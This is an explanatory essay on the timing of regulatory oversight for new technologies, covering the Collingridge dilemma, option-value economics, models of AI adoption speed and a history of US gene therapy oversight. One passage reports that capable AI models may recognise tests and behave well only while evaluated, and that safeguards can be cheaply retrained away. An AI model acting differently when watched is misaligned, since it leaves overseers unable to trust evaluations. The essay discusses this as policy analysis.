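# When to build oversight of a new technology: before or after its first proven success

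## Why the timing of regulation is hard

Governments usually assign oversight of a risky technology to a regulator, an agency that licenses products, inspects the firms behind them and can order a product off the market. A regulator needs time to hire staff who understand a new technology, collect data about it and obtain legal powers over it. If a government starts this work while the technology is still experimental, it may spend money overseeing something that never works, or write rules against the wrong danger. If it waits until the technology has proved itself, millions of people may be using it before the first inspector starts work. Regulators have faced this choice over gene therapy, driverless cars, trading algorithms and AI-designed drugs, and they now face it over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

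In 1906, before cars were common, a British Royal Commission studied the risks they posed. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman writes in *When to Regulate AI* that the main risk was thought to be the dust cars threw up behind them. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions. The commissioners could still have changed almost anything about the car, but they had no way of knowing what needed changing.

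### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know the effects are coming and can still change the technology. These conditions rarely hold at the same time. In the early years, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify restraint, and once the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, by the philosopher Marvin Croy (1996), restates this as a strict dilemma, in which controlling a technology by predicting its effects fails because the predictions are unreliable, and waiting to react fails because the technology has become rigid. Collingridge called these the prediction horn and the control horn.

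Collingridge illustrated the difficulty with the car. In 1908 its design or use would have been easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or smog. Seventy years later everyone knew about both, but change was hard. He explained that other technologies grow up around a successful one, so that altering it means altering them too, and he called this entrenchment. The environmental lawyer Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, puts more weight on politics, arguing that by the time a harm is clear, groups with an interest in the technology's survival have gathered around it and fight attempts to change it.

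Collingridge did not think the problem hopeless, but Audley Genus and Andy Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people who cite the dilemma seldom engage with the rest of his work. Because he held that early prediction was impossible, he favoured *corrigible* decisions, meaning those whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply and undo at little expense. He therefore preferred many small units to a few huge ones, and low fixed costs wherever nobody knows what a correction would cost. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, and he counted nuclear power and the US space shuttle among them.

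The dilemma is much more severe in some cases than in others. Parson reviewed over forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that control had often worked where a new technology caused a familiar kind of harm, such as smoke from a new engine. It also worked in nuclear power and civil aviation, where knowledge was poor but a small number of competent operators and a widely shared fear of disaster made strict safeguards possible. Parson conceded that a few decades with few deaths cannot show whether people managed the risk of a rare catastrophe well or were lucky. Control was harder where scientists had only just discovered the mechanism of harm, where the harm depended on how people chose to use the technology, or where one name covered a loose collection of different capabilities. Parson put artificial intelligence in that last group.

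### The pacing problem and the evidence dilemma

Even a regulator that knew exactly which rule it wanted, and so didn't face the problem of prediction, would still need a statute, a budget, recruits and a round of consultation, and the technology would keep changing in the meantime. This is the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as the situation where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". He had earlier edited a book on it with two colleagues, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). A regulator's *build time* is how long it needs to turn a decision into working oversight. The pacing problem arises when the technology takes its next step in less time than that.

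Writers often merge the slowness of building oversight with Collingridge's dilemma. The Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, for instance, treats the late regulation of cryptocurrencies as an example of both. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), they are separate problems that make each other worse. They also need different remedies. More research into a technology's effects eases Collingridge's dilemma but does not help a legislature that needs three years to pass a bill. Standing powers and a trained staff shorten the time it takes to build oversight, but they would not have alerted anyone in 1906 to climate change.

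*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than a hundred experts helped to prepare for governments, describes a more recent formulation of the problem, the "evidence dilemma". General-purpose AI improves quickly, while evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act on thin evidence may introduce measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed to harm.

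The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but the early mistake is different. In Collingridge's account, people fail early because they don't know enough to act, whereas in the evidence dilemma they can act, and the danger is that a bad rule will stay in place. Bengio and colleagues warn of entrenching ineffective interventions. Rules can become as hard to remove as technologies. The pacing problem also applies, since Bengio and colleagues observe that the speed of AI development makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern it.

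### Success, its signals and three layers of oversight

All of these formulations are about harm, but a regulator will often see a technology succeed before it hurts anyone on a large scale, and success draws in the money and users that later make the technology harder to control. A useful dividing line between "early" and "late" is therefore the *first validated success*, which is the first result, confirmed by someone other than the maker, showing that the technology does what it was meant to do. For a medicine, this might be a controlled trial whose data a drug regulator has checked. A *success signal* is any earlier evidence that such a result is coming, such as a growing number of trials or a rising test score. The timing question then becomes a forecast of how likely success is to arrive before oversight is ready, given the signals so far.

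"Oversight" here stands for several things. A regulator's *oversight capacity* has three layers:

- *Information* is data about the technology, and the legal duties that make companies report it.
- *Expertise* is staff who can interpret the data, and tests they can run for themselves.
- *Authority* is rules, and the power to enforce them by refusing a licence or halting a project.

Oversight has several layers, and a government can start each one at a different time, so whether to regulate before or after a technology's first success is not a single decision. A legislature can require companies to report accidents years before anyone can say what a safe product looks like, and it can fund a testing laboratory without giving it the power to ban anything. The layers depend on one another, since good rules need people who understand the subject and those people need data, but some do much more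 harm than others if they turn out to be unnecessary. Requiring reports on a technology that never succeeds wastes some paperwork, while banning a technology that would have been harmless loses all its benefits.

It is also possible to halt research before knowing whether a halt is necessary. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms, and some experts feared that modified organisms might spread catastrophically. Parson describes a moratorium on the research while experts assessed the danger, after which work resumed under tighter laboratory rules. It helped that the researchers formed a small, close-knit community and that much of their money came from public funders, who could attach conditions to it.

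### Acting before deployment

The case for moving early is that a technology becomes harder to control over time. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), a measure taken on poor information can prevent a cascading harm that a later, better-informed measure can no longer stop. The argument for intervening may therefore be strongest when there is little evidence. Parson makes a similar argument about genetic engineering. When hobbyists can buy a gene-editing kit for about $200, a government can no longer watch every user. It can intervene earlier, in the research itself, or hope that no serious harm follows.

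In the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků argues that testing an AI model just before release is not enough. Dangerous abilities may show up only in use, and others can retrain a safe model to remove its safeguards, in one case for as little as $200. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave well only during it, and thieves might take a dangerous model that its developer had decided never to release. Janků wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to demand safety guarantees before development begins. Bengio and colleagues have since reported that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which supports his point about tests.

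In *A Moving Target*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that lawmakers keep writing rules for the technical approach of the day, only to find that developers have moved on. His main example is the European Union's AI Act. He was writing in July 2025, just after the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht was glad the moratorium had failed, but he doubted that anyone knew enough to write comprehensive rules, and he could not say whether they should regulate models, finished systems or the companies themselves. Early restrictions can also do damage. When the United States limited stem cell research in 2001, Chesterman notes, one of the main results was that American researchers fell behind their foreign counterparts.

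Parson accepts that early controls will often be wrong and replies that they must be easy to loosen as well as to tighten, with more of the detail left to expert agencies. He admits the drawback that some power passes from elected bodies to technical ones. Leicht's own essay contains a simpler reply. He supports reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, outside evaluations and more expertise within the state, because these make sense however the technology develops. He objects to the third layer, authority, and in particular to detailed rules. His objection doesn't weaken the case for early information and expertise, and if anything strengthens it, since these would show how the target of regulation had changed.

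### Waiting until harms are visible

In 2016 the US National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, argued against broad regulation of AI research or practice. It wanted to soften rules that might raise costs or slow innovation, so long as safety and fair markets did not suffer. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser attribute to Silicon Valley libertarians the stronger view that regulators should wait until the real problems are clear.

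Regulating late has a better record than its critics tend to allow. Air pollution from cars is the classic case. According to Parson, millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began cleaning them up, and advocates of control often failed in their first attempt or two. But as the number of cars grew and engineers improved the remedies, it became easier to show that the harm was serious and the remedies affordable, and control caught up. He adds that this pattern counts as a success only if the environment doesn't collapse suddenly or irreversibly before the rules take effect.

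Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that waiting to regulate AI is itself a decision that shapes how a society develops, much like letting pollution run its course before starting the clean-up. Leicht, who is no enthusiast for early rules, gives a more specific reason to doubt that waiting will work. Statistics on jobs, growth or accidents are *lagging indicators*, which change only after the event. They work well enough when a technology spreads gradually, but a new technique can raise what AI systems do almost overnight, and a small improvement can take a system from nearly useful to transformative. The most volatile period might then be over before the statistics came out.

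Someone who favours waiting can still rely on existing law, which covers more than people suppose. Chesterman thinks the demand for new AI rules is often overstated, though he makes exceptions for human control and transparency. Existing law protects fairly well against ordinary harms such as discrimination or fraud, but poorly against irreversible harm, because a court can award damages only afterwards.

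### Provisional rules

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that governments don't have to choose between acting wrongly and not acting, because they can change a regulation once they understand the problem better. In this approach, called *adaptive regulation*, regulators expect to revise the rules and plan from the start how to collect evidence and when to review the rules. This in effect applies Collingridge's corrigibility to the rules themselves. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), from George Washington University, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies because information about them is scarce at first and the technologies keep changing.

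Rules tend to stay in place because, as Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser acknowledge, agreement on a regulation is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability to revision. They propose building learning into every stage of a rule's life so that revision becomes routine. But rules can also be revised for reasons that have little to do with learning. The European Commission announced that it would reopen the AI Act before all of it was in force, and commentators attributed the move to American pressure.

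Croy raised a deeper difficulty with corrigibility that also applies to rules. Being able to correct a mistake costs money, both for monitoring and for keeping alternatives available, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes, because nobody knew that fumes would be the problem. If prediction is impossible, Collingridge's advice gives no guidance on how much flexibility is worth paying for. Croy denied that prediction is impossible. Few technologies are wholly unknown, and people could foresee the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of a car in 1908. The sensible amount of flexibility depends on how well people can predict a technology's effects.

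Revising rules over time also assumes that people can recover from the first mistake. The George Washington paper therefore adds a separate step for extreme outcomes, in which regulators specify the worst cases and work through scenarios in advance. An adaptive regulator needs to forecast how bad the errors might be and how soon the technology will work, just as much as one that acts early or late. It also needs people gathering evidence before the first review is due, so even a government that wants to keep its rules provisional has to build two of the three layers early.

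## Comparing the cost of building early with the cost of building late

Croy complained that Collingridge gave no guidance on how much flexibility is worth paying for. Economists have had a way to estimate its value since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, asked how a government should decide whether to start a project it cannot undo.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a tract of wild land that someone could develop now or later. The simplest version, which Fisher (1997) set out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, has two periods. Development is permanent, and nobody knows what the land will be worth, developed or wild, until the start of the second period.

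Suppose that from the second period on, development will be either $100 million better than preservation or $60 million worse, with equal odds. A planner who must decide today will develop, for an expected gain of $20 million. A planner who leaves the land alone for one period learns which case holds and builds only in the good one, for an expected gain of $50 million. The $30 million difference is the *option value* of waiting. It equals E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]), where D and P are the later benefits of developing and preserving, and E is the average over the possible outcomes. Option value is never negative, because a planner can always ignore the extra information. Developing at once is still right if the first period's benefits exceed $30 million.

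Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached the same result for business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In their example, a firm can sink money into a factory now or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Being able to wait works like a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Fisher proved that the land problem and the factory problem are formally equivalent, and he stressed that waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns something from it. Hanemann noted in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that the original argument assumes information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land, an assumption that is disputed for AI.

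### Rules and technologies are both hard to undo

Will Rinehart applied the idea to AI legislation in *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. A government that has not yet legislated holds an option, and he argues that when technology pulls ahead of the law, the best response is often to wait. Some historical cases support him. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which the US Congress tried to settle the law on home taping just before the personal computer made most of it obsolete. They also think overregulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because more reactors would have reduced air pollution.

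But waiting is also a decision, as Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser observed. According to the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, lost benefits and money spent on a policy can both be irreversible. Robertson's *Timing the Regulatory Tightrope* (2023) describes the political resistance that Parson noted, in the case of new financial products such as cryptoassets and money market funds. Regulators who wait make fewer mistakes, but they also have fewer options by the time they act.

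Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that policymakers learn about a technology only as its industry grows, but that growth also gives the industry the political power to block the regulation they come to want. The crypto industry, for example, was the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. In this account, waiting erodes the ability to regulate later, which it was supposed to preserve. How quickly the industry gains power matters more than the fact that it does. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff in climate policy, where carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better if learning is slow and tipping points are near.

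Uncertainty about a technology can justify delaying detailed rules while building oversight capacity early. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can adopt AI fully, run a small pilot or wait. More uncertainty raises the value of waiting, but it also raises the value of the pilot, because the firm can lose only a limited amount on it and will expand only if the results are good. Hiring a few experts and collecting reports is a regulator's equivalent of a pilot. Winter and Bullock base their strategy on this idea. Like Leicht, they would hold back on detailed rules, but they would spend almost without limit on information, staff and flexible powers. Reporting can take very little work. They estimate that a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

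Capacity is not perfectly reversible either. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) concedes that a libertarian might see building capacity as handing the government a hammer and promising that agencies won't "start hallucinating nails", and he cannot rule out abuse. Callander goes further and proposes that the legislature assign authority over AI before the industry is strong, perhaps to a new agency. He asks how different American finance might look if Congress had created its consumer protection bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s. The two proposals are compatible because a legislature can decide who will hold a power long before anyone writes a rule under it.

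### Formal models of when to slow down

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may prove disastrous. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely, so adoption should start slowly and speed up.

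In one illustration, the technology has a 20% initial chance of being disastrous, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot abandon it. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is disastrous is still about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

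Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay matters little by comparison. When the damage is small relative to the technology's output, a better technology should instead spread faster. Private firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A regulator can improve matters by keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

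All this assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In his two-period model, the chance of noticing a harm equals the rate of adoption, so people learn nothing about a technology that nobody uses. If adoption is reversible, a regulator should often speed it up. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1, plus damage of 4 if it is harmful, and the second period counts nine-tenths as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. With learning, it is worthwhile up to about 39%, because people who discover the harm in the first period can stop using the technology in the second.

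When adoption is irreversible, a regulator who expects the technology to be beneficial should slow down, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, while a pessimistic one may want to allow a little adoption to learn more. Gans thinks laboratory testing works for things like drugs and buildings but less well where people change their behaviour in response, as they do to a social media algorithm. The disagreement is therefore partly empirical, and the answer can differ from one harm to the next. Testers can check before release whether an AI model could help build a weapon, but its effect on schoolchildren's motivation is much harder to find that way.

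Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow both kinds of learning at once. Their regulator does not know what the firm has learned privately or how much it cares about harm to others. An adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period and changes as evidence comes in, gives the best worst-case result. Of the policies that achieve this result, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training the largest AI models premature in hindsight, since stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling. That is weak evidence about whether a pause was a bad choice given what people knew in 2023.

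Delaying a technology is useful only if someone uses the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), studies a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe from frontier AI and to delay development by no more than a year. In the paper's scenario, the strongest model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. Bringing it under the cap takes at least 17 months with every chip devoted to safety, and the deadline leaves 30 months for safety research and everything else. If safety research is much less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. At the lowest productivity at which one of the policies still works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures rest on one forecasting group's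 judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Still, whether both promises can be kept clearly depends on that productivity, and a regulator would have to commit before knowing it.

Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Koh and Sanguanmoo all assume that the regulator can act as soon as it decides to, but real regulators take time to build. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention that slower scaling would give more time to build institutions, but they leave open who would set a speed limit and how anyone would monitor it.

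### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose oversight capacity costs c a year to maintain while the regulator waits for a technology's first validated success. After the success, the technology does harm worth h a year that working capacity would prevent. Building the capacity takes L years, during which it prevents no harm. Success comes at random, at a rate of λ a year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. After the success, the regulator pays for the capacity whether it built early or late, so those costs don't affect the comparison.

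Now consider putting off the start by a month. The regulator saves a month of c. It loses a month of h, but only if success arrives before the capacity would have been ready. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−λL), so building now beats starting at success when

h × (1 − e^(−λL)) > c.

Building early is worthwhile only if the chance that success arrives within the build time exceeds c/h. If c is $50 million, h is $200 million and the build time L is three years, that chance must exceed 25%. This corresponds to a λ of about 0.096 per year, or an average wait of a little over ten years.

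At λ = 0.25, there is a 53% chance that the first success comes before the capacity is ready, even if the regulator starts building now. Building now costs $50 million a year for an average of four years, or $200 million, plus an expected $178 million in unprevented harm, for a total of about $378 million. A regulator who waits for the first success always faces three unprotected years, which cost $600 million.

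| Yearly rate λ | Chance of success within 3 years | Expected cost of building now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14% | $1,043 million | $600 million |
| 0.096 | 25% | $600 million | $600 million |
| 0.25 | 53% | $378 million | $600 million |
| 0.50 | 78% | $389 million | $600 million |

The top row shows the cost of a false alarm, in which the agency sits idle for 20 years on average. In the bottom row, success often comes before the regulator is ready, even if building starts now, and only a shorter build time would help. A shorter build time also weakens the case for starting early. If the regulator took one year to build, then at λ = 0.25 waiting would cost $200 million and building now would cost $223 million.

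If λ is constant, the regulator learns nothing from a year without success, so waiting has no option value and the best decision next year is the same as today's. In practice, estimates of λ change as trials accumulate or test scores rise. While the estimate is rising, the regulator should wait until the chance of success within the build time exceeds c/h, then start building. Estimating λ from real measurements is a separate problem.

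The example ignores discounting and leaves out several things that could change the answer. It counts only the cost of capacity to taxpayers, but a new agency may also issue early rules that slow the technology. If these cost the public another $60 million a year in lost benefits, the required chance rises from 25% to 55%, and at λ = 0.25 the regulator should wait. The agency may also build the wrong capacity, for example by hiring specialists in a method that engineers then drop. If the capacity prevents only half the harm, the required chance is 50%, and at λ = 0.25 the actual chance is only just above that.

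The possibility of catastrophic harm favours building early. As h grows, c/h shrinks towards zero, and almost any chance of success justifies building now. Winter and Bullock reason this way when they write that governments should spend heavily on preparing for transformative AI even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted. The argument is sound if only money is at stake, but early measures can also slow a beneficial technology or make a disaster more likely, and those losses can be just as large.

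An early agency may also struggle to keep its experts, because the work is dull when there is nothing to regulate and Bullock doubts that governments can match what AI companies pay. If the experts leave in the sixth year and the technology succeeds in the seventh, the regulator has paid for early capacity and still has to start again. If it raises its spending to $70 million a year to keep them, the chance of success within three years must exceed 35% for building early to be worth the cost.

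## Gene therapy, 1974 to 2003: oversight built before the first cure

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, usually with a disabled virus called a vector. American scientists began to organise oversight of the underlying technique in 1974, sixteen years before the first approved attempt to treat a patient with gene therapy and twenty-six years before the first clear cure. If an early start were enough to make oversight work, oversight of gene therapy should have worked.

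### From a moratorium to a committee

By 1974 biologists could copy spliced DNA, called recombinant DNA, inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. That July the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee.

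Parson credited this moratorium to a small, close-knit profession. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In October 1974 the NIH created its committee, later called the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC).

In February 1975, about 150 scientists and some lawyers met at Asilomar in California to decide whether the moratorium should continue. They concluded that research could resume with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment, but that the riskiest work should still wait. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* said that the technique had no practical use yet, but that there was "every reason to believe" it would have one. The NIH based its guidelines on these conclusions and issued them in June 1976,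 almost two years after Berg's letter. The guidelines specified safe facilities and practices and required each research institution to have a biosafety committee.

The guidelines were not law. Some officials wanted formal regulations, and members of Congress proposed bills that would have covered privately funded work, but none of the bills passed. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014) explains that the guidelines therefore applied only to institutions that received NIH money for recombinant DNA research. Many others followed them voluntarily.

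### Rules for human trials, written in advance

Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, soon exposed the limits of this arrangement. In 1980 he tried to insert a working gene into the bone marrow cells of two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. His university's review board had turned the experiment down, so he treated one patient in Israel and the other in Italy. The treatment failed. The NIH had no means of stopping him beforehand, but it barred him from funding afterwards, and he was censured for misleading the foreign regulators. According to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, Cline answered his critics by saying he knew of nobody else in the country with the same combination of skills.

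By 1982 the RAC was running out of work, because recombinant DNA had proved generally safe in the laboratory and the fear that modified bacteria would escape had faded. That year a presidential commission on medical ethics published *Splicing Life*, which rejected the idea that gene splicing had opened a Pandora's box but recommended more oversight of the ethics of gene therapy. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, the report suggested a new job for the RAC. In 1983 the RAC agreed to help the NIH respond to the report, and a working group recommended that the RAC review the first human trials.

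The government had prepared for a danger that never materialised, but it could then put the same committee to work on a different one. Starting early risks building the wrong capacity, but here much of it was reusable. The committee's members already knew the science and held public meetings, so adapting it took a new subcommittee and new questions.

By 1985, a subcommittee led by the ethicist LeRoy Walters had drafted the "Points to Consider", which contained more than a hundred questions about the science and ethics of a proposed trial. The questions covered only treatments whose genetic changes a patient's children would not inherit. No one had yet submitted a protocol, the detailed plan for a trial, so the drafters had time to take public comments and revise the document.

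The first protocol the RAC approved came from the cancer surgeon Steven Rosenberg, who wanted to put a marker gene into immune cells to follow them in the body, not to treat anyone. The Institute of Medicine blames the delay in approval on the researchers, who were reluctant to hand over safety data because they feared it would hurt their chances of publication. In *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, Rosenberg instead recalls that the committee split and that the NIH director, James Wyngaarden, insisted on unanimity. His team supplied more data, and in December 1988 the members approved the study by 13 votes to none, with one abstention. The activist Jeremy Rifkin then sued over the review process, which delayed the study by several more months. Rosenberg treated the first patient on May 22, 1989.

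The first approved therapeutic trial followed in 1990 and treated two girls with a severe immune deficiency caused by the lack of an enzyme, adenosine deaminase.

### Two federal reviews of the same trial

By this time the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States, was also reviewing gene therapy. It had claimed authority over the field in 1984 and issued its own guidance in 1991. An investigator at an NIH-funded university needed clearance from the FDA, the RAC, a local ethics board and the local biosafety committee.

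The two federal reviews differed mainly in what the public could see. The FDA worked in private, because the law protects the commercial information that companies submit. Its authority covered every trial, whoever paid for it, and it could stop a trial at once. The RAC had to announce its meetings, let the public take part and publish detailed transcripts. Its members publicly discussed the animal data, the trial design and the wording of the consent form so that other scientists and future patients could learn from them. Of the three layers of oversight, the RAC was strongest in information and expertise, while the FDA had most of the authority.

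As trials multiplied in the early 1990s, many protocols resembled one another, and researchers complained about the extra review. In 1995 the NIH and the FDA agreed that the FDA would take primary responsibility and that the RAC would publicly review only novel protocols. An FDA official, Philip Noguchi, had suggested that his agency also adopt the Points to Consider, according to the Federal Register (1995). In 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the RAC. According to the official notice, the NIH had always given up oversight of parts of the field as they "reached maturity". Public objections saved the RAC, but in 1997 it lost its power to approve or reject trials.

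Gene therapy was hardly mature at the time of this change, although the change resembles what Parson recommended, a rule that officials loosen as experience grows. A 1995 NIH review had found significant problems "in all basic aspects of gene therapy". Four years later, according to the BMJ article *Gene therapy*, more than 3,000 patients had taken part in trials and people regarded the early trials as unsuccessful. By February 2000 the NIH had registered 372 trials, and 89% of them were small first-stage studies of safety. The number of trials had risen for a decade without a clear cure, so it would have been a misleading sign of success. The growing workload seems to have contributed more to the change than any evidence of safety did.

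*Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), a report by an NIH working group, described oversight after the RAC lost its power to approve protocols. About a tenth of protocols received a public review. Researchers could enrol patients as soon as the FDA and the two local committees agreed, even if the RAC had not yet discussed the trial. The working group thought the loss of approval power had probably made membership less attractive and led researchers to think the committee's advice was unimportant.

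### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Tucson with a partial deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase, an enzyme the liver needs to clear ammonia from the blood. Complete deficiency usually kills in infancy. Gelsinger was in a coma in December 1998, but by the following year diet and drugs largely controlled his illness. In *The Gelsinger Case*, the physician Robert Steinbrook describes how Gelsinger came to join a trial at the University of Pennsylvania that could not be expected to help him.

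The trial was a Phase I study to find a safe dose. The researchers put a working copy of the gene into a modified adenovirus, a relative of the viruses that cause colds, and infused it into the artery that feeds the liver. They planned six doses, each for a group of three or four people, rising from 2 billion to 600 billion virus particles per kilogram of body weight, with the highest dose three times the one below it. On September 13, 1999, Gelsinger, the eighteenth participant, became the second to receive the highest dose, a total of 38 trillion particles. About 18 hours later he became confused and jaundiced. His organs failed, and he died on September 17, the first person whose death doctors attributed directly to gene transfer.

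The RAC investigated and concluded in NIH's *Assessment of Adenoviral Vector Safety and Toxicity* (2002) that the virus had most likely set off an overwhelming immune reaction. The dose appeared to have saturated the liver and spilled into other organs. Toxic effects had appeared over a very narrow range of doses, so the investigators suggested raising doses in equal steps near that range instead of multiplying them.

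The RAC had worried about this trial beforehand. The researchers had first planned to treat dying newborns but switched to adults with mild disease. This was partly because such adults could give better consent than the parents of a dying child, and partly because side effects would be hard to recognise in babies who were already dying. However, these adults had much more to lose. In December 1995, when it still had to approve such trials, the RAC debated this choice and the plan to infuse the virus directly into the liver's blood supply. It approved the trial by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions, and the researchers agreed to use the general bloodstream instead. When the FDA approved the protocol in 1997, it asked them to go back to the liver, reasoning that the virus would travel there anyway, and nobody told the RAC. No one can know whether the other route would have saved Gelsinger, but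 the FDA had reversed a safeguard that the RAC had obtained.

The researchers had also broken their own rules. Gelsinger's liver function was below the trial's minimum on the day of the infusion. Earlier participants had suffered liver reactions severe enough that the protocol required the team to halt the trial, but it neither did so nor told the FDA immediately. The team also failed to report promptly that monkeys had died after high doses of an adenovirus vector, and the consent form omitted the deaths. It had agreed to exclude more people at risk of liver damage but did not.

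The university maintained that the death was not foreseeable. The monkey data give this some support, since monkeys died at about fifteen times Gelsinger's dose but had only minor liver damage at his dose. That does not explain why the researchers carried on after the reactions in earlier participants. Steinbrook also describes a conflict of interest. The lead scientist, James Wilson, and his family owned 30% of a company that held rights to his discoveries and gave his institute more than $4 million a year. Wilson denied that money influenced any clinical decision.

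In January 2000 the FDA shut down every trial at Wilson's institute. In 2005 the university paid $517,496 to settle a government case, and Wilson accepted restrictions on his research with patients until 2010. Neither admitted wrongdoing. California Healthline's *Gene Therapy* reports that FDA officials told a Senate hearing they had missed the violations because they had too few staff to inspect sites and relied on researchers' written reports instead.

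### The reports that never arrived

After Gelsinger's death, the NIH asked everyone who had run a trial with an adenovirus vector for their safety data. The guidelines already required researchers to immediately report every serious adverse event, meaning a death or grave illness during a trial. The replies covered 93 trials and 691 such events, according to The Cancer Letter's *Republican Contenders Slam FDA Decision* (2000). Researchers had previously reported only 39 of them, or under 6%, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, at the time.

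Many participants had advanced cancer or other severe illnesses and would have fallen gravely ill or died in any case, so the figure does not mean that gene therapy had secretly harmed hundreds of people. Their illnesses also made the missing reports important, because researchers could distinguish the vector's effects from the disease's only by comparing many small trials. One trial had stopped in June 1999 after three of its first six participants died and another fell seriously ill, and the NIH found out only after Gelsinger's death.

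Having two regulators may be part of the explanation. In NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (2001), officials explained that the NIH guidelines required reports of all serious events, even if the treatment did not seem responsible. The FDA wanted rapid reports only of unexpected events that the treatment might have caused. A researcher who had satisfied the FDA could easily have thought that was enough, but this does not excuse the Pennsylvania team, which had not told the FDA either. The FDA could not make up for missing NIH reports by publishing what it knew, because it had to keep companies' reports confidential.

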